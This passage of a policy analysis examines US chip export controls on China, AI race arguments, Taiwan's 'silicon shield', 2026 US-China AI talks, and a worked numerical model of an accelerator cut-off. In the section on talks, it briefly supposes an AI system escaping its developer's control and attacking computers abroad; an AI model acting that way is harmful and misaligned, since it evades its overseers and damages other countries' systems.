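The main argument for controls is that a country with a long lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the United States to stay well ahead, use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In the race model, a wider lead allows more caution if enmity stays constant. The leader could do a lot of testing in nine extra months if it chose to.

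Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to accept American superintelligence without attacking first, and then either agree to American safety rules or lose a confrontation with bearable damage. Washington would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The objection about China is weaker against chip controls than against a crash programme, since controls can lengthen the lead without any American developer speeding up. The objection about Washington applies to both, because the leader in the race model slows down only if it cares about disaster, and controls don't make it care more.

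A second argument is that controls reduce the number of developers in the race. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams usually mean more danger. Even well-meaning developers can misjudge whether a system is safe, and one mistake may be enough to cause a disaster. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. With two developers, it is 19 percent. Scarce chips could keep less cautious developers out of the race, or delay them until researchers know more about safety.

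Export controls are most effective at keeping developers out of the race when those developers would be far behind the leaders anyway. China's leading companies already have enough chips to compete, and a government can give scarce chips to its strongest developers. Efficient training methods also let a developer with few chips eventually reach a given level of ability. In these cases, controls may delay developers, but they don't remove them from the race.

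The third argument is that the concentrated supply chain would make an agreement to limit computing power easier to check. Most advanced accelerators have to pass through TSMC and a few memory makers, much as uranium has to pass through enrichment plants that inspectors can visit. The manufacturers could record where every chip went, and inspectors could compare the records with data centres' electricity use. If a country broke the limit, the suppliers could stop its deliveries. Limiting AI by treaty would be harder if dozens of countries made good accelerators.

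This may be the best long-term reason for preserving American and allied leverage. But controls also reduce that leverage, because they encourage China to build a supply chain that foreigners can't inspect and have created a hidden stock of chips. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips is about half of China's estimated total computing power, including what it rents, so an inspector would find it hard to tell whether China was within any limit.

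An agreement would face other difficulties. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI don't. In the race model, such research would help whoever won, because each developer could be safer at the same speed.

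### Does dependence on Taiwan's factories deter war?

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Some Taiwanese and American officials have described the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield". A war would probably stop TSMC's factories, which would hurt China as well as other countries. The United States would also have more reason to defend Taiwan because it depends on the island's chips.

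Controls weaken the first part of that protection. Suppose losing Taiwan's chips would mean a loss of 100 for the United States and 40 for China, in whatever units the two governments care about. If controls stop China from buying the best chips, its loss might fall to 10. In Elliott and Jackson's terms, the ratio of American to Chinese losses rises from 2.5 to 10. If Beijing cared mainly about its position in AI relative to Washington's, a blockade would become more attractive, because it would cut off the American supply while depriving China of few accelerators it could legally buy.

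China is less likely to attack Taiwan than the arithmetic suggests. It still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan that the controls don't cover. In a war it would also lose trade, shipping and possibly access to dollar finance, which together matter much more than accelerators. Seizing the factories would give Beijing little, because they couldn't run for long without foreign supplies. The decision would also depend on Taiwan's politics and the military balance, neither of which has much to do with chips.

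The United States imported more goods from Taiwan than from China in the first months of 2026, according to PBS's *Trump and Xi hold meeting as China state visit begins*, and President Trump has pushed chipmakers to build in America to make the country less dependent on Taiwan. If they do, a blockade would give Beijing less power over American AI, which is likely to reduce the danger of an attack aimed at chips. But Washington would also lose one of its reasons to defend Taiwan, which could increase the danger of an attack aimed at the island itself.

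The public evidence doesn't suggest that chip controls have changed China's position on Taiwan. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* called Taiwan the "first red line" in relations with Washington. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Xi's warnings at the summit were largely consistent with earlier ones, and Beijing wanted to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new export controls. If Beijing expects time to help it, it has little reason to attack early. Rendall and colleagues are more worried, because they think an AI race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

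### What the two governments did in 2025 and 2026

China responded to each tightening of export controls by investing in its own chips. More chips would help it race, but it would also want them if it only feared another cut-off. Its motive is easier to judge from what it does when it can choose between speed and independence.

The H200 offered Chinese leaders such a choice. If they had thought that the next year or two would decide who dominated AI, they would have bought every H200 they could get. But the sales that Washington approved in May were still stalled in September (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" while China built up its own industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing may have been holding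 out for better terms, and rented or smuggled chips made waiting easier. Even so, the stalled sales are good evidence that China was not racing desperately to dominate AI.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing. They add that Washington wouldn't have allowed H200 sales if it had been racing consistently. However, their evidence on China is mostly public, and a secret programme would leave few public traces.

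The United States, which imposes the controls, shows the clearest sign of a willingness to give up safety for speed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects its assumptions that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that moving faster makes a country more secure. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

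That figure describes tests from 2024 and early 2025, and scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for everyone. But strict chip controls were in force then, and they evidently didn't produce a wide and lasting lead in test results. American politicians who see a small gap may conclude that safety rules would put their country's lead at risk, even though it has several times as much computing power.

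### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments discussed AI at the May summit but signed nothing. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their published texts were almost the same, but the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council used "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

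The US-China agreement on a "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel is thin. It is unclear what type of incident would trigger a call or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

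If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation through an incident channel might keep that country from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel can't solve the commitment problem, because it doesn't limit what either side can build or do later. The dialogue could do more. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would make both countries' AI safer without changing who was ahead.

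Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad six days later, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If controls easily destroyed cooperation, they should have done so then, but the meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm hour in which neither leader let the chip dispute spoil the tone. By early December China had still not taken the countermeasures it had threatened.

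Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account is weaker evidence than a signed text would be. The promise would also be easy to keep, because it doesn't slow the training of any model. Still, it addresses one danger of a race, that a government afraid of losing time in a crisis might let a machine decide whether to fire.

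The two governments were therefore able to tighten controls and talk about safety in the same week. This was a mild test, because both wanted to keep the trade truce and expected to meet again in Miami in December. It also came too soon to show how Beijing will react once Chinese developers lose the computing power they rent.

### Causes other than the controls

Rivalry between the two countries leads to export controls, but also to military spending, nationalist speeches and suspicion of each other's AI. All of these would tend to rise together even if the controls had no effect. The controls have also been tightened only a few times, mostly alongside tariffs, sanctions or summits, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the chip rules by comparing before and after.

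American companies would have strong reasons to hurry even without a Chinese rival, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another for customers and investors. Many also dislike regulation for commercial reasons, and the threat from China is a convenient argument against it. China's policy of replacing foreign chips began before 2022, and the dispute over Taiwan is older than the chip industry.

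The talks can't be credited to the controls either. The September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The timing of the November rule also has more than one explanation. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

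The controls' influence is easiest to trace in where China gets its computing power. They gave Chinese companies reasons to smuggle chips and stronger reasons to buy from Huawei. These changes don't amount to a dangerous race, but they mean that outsiders will be able to count a smaller share of China's chips if the two governments ever want to limit AI that way.

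## A worked assessment of a chip cut-off

Rerouting, domestic production and retaliation all reduce a controller's leverage, but at different speeds. The calculation below combines them for an imaginary country. It uses simple, illustrative numbers, and late-2026 estimates replace the main ones later.

### The target's shortage

Suppose the target needs 100 units of accelerators a year. It imports 85 and makes 15, and the controller stops all 85.

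1. Rerouting recovers 20 percent of the lost imports, or 17 units.
2. Supply falls to 15 + 17 = 32 units, which leaves a shortfall of 68.
3. If demand stays at 100 and rerouting at 17, home output must reach 83 to close the gap.
4. The time this takes depends on how fast home output grows:

years = log(output needed ÷ present output) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth)

At 50 percent growth, that is log(83 ÷ 15) ÷ log(1.5), or 4.2 years. At 25 percent, it is 7.7 years. In the faster case, the target goes without 68 units in the first year, about 61 in the second, 49 in the third, 32 in the fourth and 7 in the fifth. The shortfall totals 217 units, more than two years of normal supply.

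Growing demand changes the answer a great deal. If demand and rerouted supply both grow 40 percent a year, the home output needed also grows 40 percent a year. Home output growing 50 percent a year then rises only about 7 percent a year relative to what is needed (1.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.07), so the gap takes about 25 years to close. If home output grows 25 percent a year, the gap never closes.

An accelerator also needs both a processor and memory, so the scarcer one limits output:

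home output = the smaller of (units the logic chips allow, units the memory allows)

Suppose logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each start at enough for 15 units, and logic grows 50 percent a year while HBM grows 25 percent. After four years the target has enough logic for 76 units but enough HBM for only 37, so it makes 37. The gap takes 7.7 years to close, the same as if both inputs had grown 25 percent a year. If HBM doubled every year instead, closing the gap would still take 4.2 years, because logic would then be the limit.

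### The controller's losses

All damage is measured in multiples of an accelerator's price so that the two sides can be compared. If an accelerator is worth twice its price to the target, the target loses 1 for each missing unit and 68 in the first year. This excludes the extra price it pays for rerouted units.

The controller's firms still sell the 17 units that get through, so they lose 68 sales. If other customers buy three quarters of those units, 17 stay unsold. If half the price of each would have been profit, the lost profit is 8.5. Assuming retaliation adds 10 a year, the controller loses 18.5 in total. Elliott and Jackson's ratio of the target's damage to the controller's is then 68 ÷ 18.5, or 3.7. The ratio would be higher if each side's damage were measured as a percentage of its own GDP and the controller had the larger economy.

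For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling. Those events differ from a ban on accelerators, so the estimate shows only that a ratio of about 3 is not unreasonable.

The ratio falls every year because the target's shortage shrinks while the controller's costs continue. It drops below 1 after 3.6 years, when the shortage is down to 18.5 units. The cut-off therefore starts to cost the controller more than it costs the target about seven months before the shortage ends.

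These results depend heavily on sales to those other customers. If nobody else bought the chips, as ITIF assumes, lost profit would rise from 8.5 to 34, the first-year ratio would fall to 1.5, and the controller's losses would overtake the target's after 2.4 years.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the table, leverage counts as durable if the target is still losing more than the controller after three years. The result counts as fragility if the controller's losses overtake the target's within one year, because the cut-off then mainly spreads damage. Anything in between counts as short-lived leverage. The one-year and three-year limits are judgements, and a government with a different purpose might choose others.

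| Assumption changed | Damage ratio, first year | Years until gap closes | Years until controller loses more | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | Durable |
| Recovered share 0%, not 20% | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 | Durable |
| Recovered share 50% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Short-lived |
| Recovered share 80% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | Fragility |
| Logic and memory both grow 25%, not 50% | 3.7 | 7.7 | 6.5 | Durable |
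| Logic and memory both grow 100% | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Short-lived |
| Memory alone grows 10% | 3.7 | 18 | 15 | Durable |
| Memory alone grows 100% | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | Durable |
| Retaliation costs 0, not 10 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Durable |
| Retaliation costs 40 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 | Short-lived |
| Retaliation costs 80 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0 | Fragility |

Of the changes in the table, only rerouting and retaliation change the result to fragility. Leverage stops being durable once rerouting recovers about 39 percent of the lost imports, and the result becomes fragility at about 76 percent. For retaliation, the corresponding thresholds are costs of about 24 and 52 units. Faster home production shortens the leverage, but production would have to more than quadruple in a year to produce fragility by itself. Slow memory growth prolongs the leverage more than any other change.

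Changing one assumption at a time doesn't show the effect of changing two together. A recovered share of 60 percent gives short-lived leverage on its own, and so does a retaliation loss of 30. When both apply, the target loses 34 in the first year and the controller loses slightly more, so the result is fragility from the start.

Based on the earlier estimates of smuggled and rented computing power, the recovered share was between 35 and 74 percent for the years up to 2025. In this example, the low end of that range indicates durable leverage and the high end is close to fragility. The November 2026 rule on renting should lower the share, unless smuggling replaces the lost rentals.

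Retaliation could affect the verdict even more. If the 85 imported units were worth $50 billion, the 52 units of damage needed for a verdict of fragility would be about $31 billion a year. Aguilar and colleagues put American losses from an 18-month squeeze on rare earths at $90 billion to $180 billion a year. Even at the low end, the expected cost reaches $31 billion a year if the chance of China responding this way is just over one in three. The controller's case then depends on the squeeze being unlikely, or on computing power being worth far more to China than twice the price of the chips.

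The losses from the November rule look small by comparison. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If a quarter of that business never found another customer, and half of that quarter would have been profit, the loss would be about $1.6 billion, and Asian cloud companies would bear part of it.

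### The same calculation with late-2026 figures

For China, the result depends mostly on how one measures demand, and the simplest way is to count chips. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC, reported by Reuters, for the first half of 2026. Suppliers shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. If all the chips not made by Nvidia were Chinese, China already made 66 percent of the accelerators it bought.

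But chip counts overstate China's independence. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work. Nvidia's better chips are also a minority of its total. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November, so most of IDC's 678,000 must be other products.

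Computing power is a better measure for AI. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026 are about 80 percent of China's domestic output, which would make the total 1.1 million H100e. Some of that output relies on stockpiled or smuggled memory. About 990,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use memory that Chinese firms could supply, and each has roughly half the computing power of an H100. Without foreign memory, China may therefore be able to sustain domestic output of only 500,000 H100e.

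China's demand is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what it would buy without controls. Nvidia and China's own chipmakers will produce about 24 million H100e in 2026. If China would have taken 15 to 25 percent of that, its demand would be 3.6 million to 6 million H100e a year. The true figure would be higher, since the 24 million leaves out chips from Google, AMD and others.

China's official plans imply a much smaller need. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) of AI computing capacity, backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The report's target equals about 10 million H100s if it is measured at 16-bit precision, or 5 million if at 8-bit. China had about 1.9 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, including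 smuggled chips, so it would need to add between 0.6 million and 1.6 million a year through 2030.

| Measure of China's demand | Needed per year | Home output | When the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, no growth | 4.0 million chips | 2.7 million chips | In 1 to 2 years |
| Official 2030 target | 0.6–1.6 million H100e | 0.5–1.1 million H100e | Between now and 2029 |
| 15–25% of 2026 supply, no growth | 3.6–6.0 million H100e | 0.5–1.1 million H100e | 2029 or 2030 |
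| 15–25% of Nvidia's supply as it grows | 15–25 million H100e in 2028 | About 1 million H100e in 2028 | Probably after 2030 |

The first row assumes that rerouting recovers 20 percent of lost imports and that domestic output grows by 25 to 50 percent a year. The third row uses the wider range of 35 to 74 percent for the share recovered by rerouting. The official target and the 2026-supply measure also rely on an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, in which Huawei's output rises from about 1 million H100e in 2028 to between 12 million and 18 million in 2030. To reach that output, Chinese firms would have to start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Some forecasts put total memory wafer starts at 1.4 million a month.

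Logic chips look unlikely to be the limit before then. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Memory is much tighter. Hart writes that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one new data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

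Huawei is also working on its own memory. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei researchers will present a custom design at a conference in February, with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current generation. But in early December the company was still asking prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. The new design adds nothing to the memory side of the formula until a factory can make it in volume.

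Forecasts of demand growth also differ. IDC expects the number of accelerators shipped in China to rise 19 percent in 2026, while TrendForce expected the market for high-end AI chips to grow more than 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Both rates are below Epoch AI's estimate that computing power sold worldwide grows about 150 percent a year. In the original example, with domestic output growing 50 percent a year, the gap closes in 7.4 years if demand grows 19 percent a year and never closes if demand grows 60 percent.

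Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports the fastest forecast of substitution. If the analysts it cites are right, there would be few imports left to cut off. A target that imported only 10 units out of 100 would lose 8 under a ban with 20 percent rerouting. The controller would lose 11, nearly all of it from the same retaliation as before.

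The official target is probably the most relevant measure for bargaining, since it suggests how much computing power Beijing thinks it needs. By that measure, the leverage from finished accelerators could be gone before 2030. The last row matters more to a government that wants to keep China far behind, and by that measure the leverage looks durable.

### Would the method have worked in October 2022?

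Nvidia held about 90 percent of China's market before the first broad controls, so the same method would have started with 90 units imported and 10 made at home. With the other assumptions unchanged, the result would have been durable leverage, with a first-year shortfall of 72 units, a damage ratio of 3.8, and the controller's losses overtaking the target's after 4.5 years, in spring 2027.

The method would have exaggerated the shortage. With domestic output growing at 50 percent, its result would have been that China lacked about two thirds of the computing power it wanted over the first three years. By the earlier estimates, China obtained about 2.5 million H100e by the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips, when it might otherwise have had 3 million to 5 million, a shortfall of 16 to 49 percent.

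The error arose mainly because the method assumed a complete ban, but Nvidia kept selling China chips redesigned to comply with the rules. Rerouting also recovered far more than 20 percent. An analyst in 2022 could have allowed for redesigned chips by reading the rule's thresholds, but had little basis for predicting how much China would smuggle or rent.

The estimate of home production holds up better. Output growing at 25 to 50 percent a year would have covered 22 to 41 percent of China's needs after three and a half years. The 2026 figures put the share at 18 to 31 percent by computing power and 66 percent by number of chips. This is a weak test, because someone choosing growth rates in 2026 knows roughly what happened. Some of the production counted as Chinese also used foreign wafers. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million worth of advanced wafers from TSMC through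 a shell company.

For the country imposing the controls, the method would have correctly predicted that sales elsewhere would make up for most of those lost in China, though few people in 2022 foresaw the size of the AI boom. It would have got the timing of retaliation wrong, because it assumes the same loss from retaliation every year. China's restrictions on mineral exports did little harm until April 2025, then forced some car factories to close within weeks.

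The overall verdict was about right on how well the cut-off would deny China computing power, since China still has much less than it would probably have bought without it. But the verdict overstated the cut-off's value for bargaining. By late 2026 Beijing was leaving approved H200 sales stalled, although by this method Washington should have held the upper hand until the following spring.

### What the calculation leaves out

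Stockpiles would delay the damage. If the target in the example had stored 68 units, it would have no shortage in the first year, and its total shortfall would drop from 217 to 149. The controller would still lose 18.5 in that first year. Stockpiled parts have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM Chinese firms bought before the December 2024 controls was enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips. The example also ignores accelerators the target already owns, so it overstates how soon a ban would hurt.

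H100 equivalents leave out memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's instead of about 1 percent, on Epoch AI's estimates. Answering users' questions depends heavily on bandwidth, so a country that used its chips mostly for that would be closer to its rivals than the table suggests.

Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Suppose poor software lets each home-made accelerator do only 70 percent of the work of an imported one. Home output would then have to reach 119 units instead of 83, which would take about 11 months longer at 50 percent growth unless better software closed the gap.

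The calculation's most serious omission is strategic reaction. It treats home growth, rerouting and retaliation as fixed and independent, but governments and companies adjust all three in response to a ban. In Clayton and colleagues' theory, a threat alone can prompt subsidies at home. If subsidies raised home growth from 25 to 50 percent, the shortage would end after 4.2 years instead of 7.7. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. They would then need more of the scarce chips inside China for training, and could spread the running of models across foreign data centres in amounts too small to need a licence.
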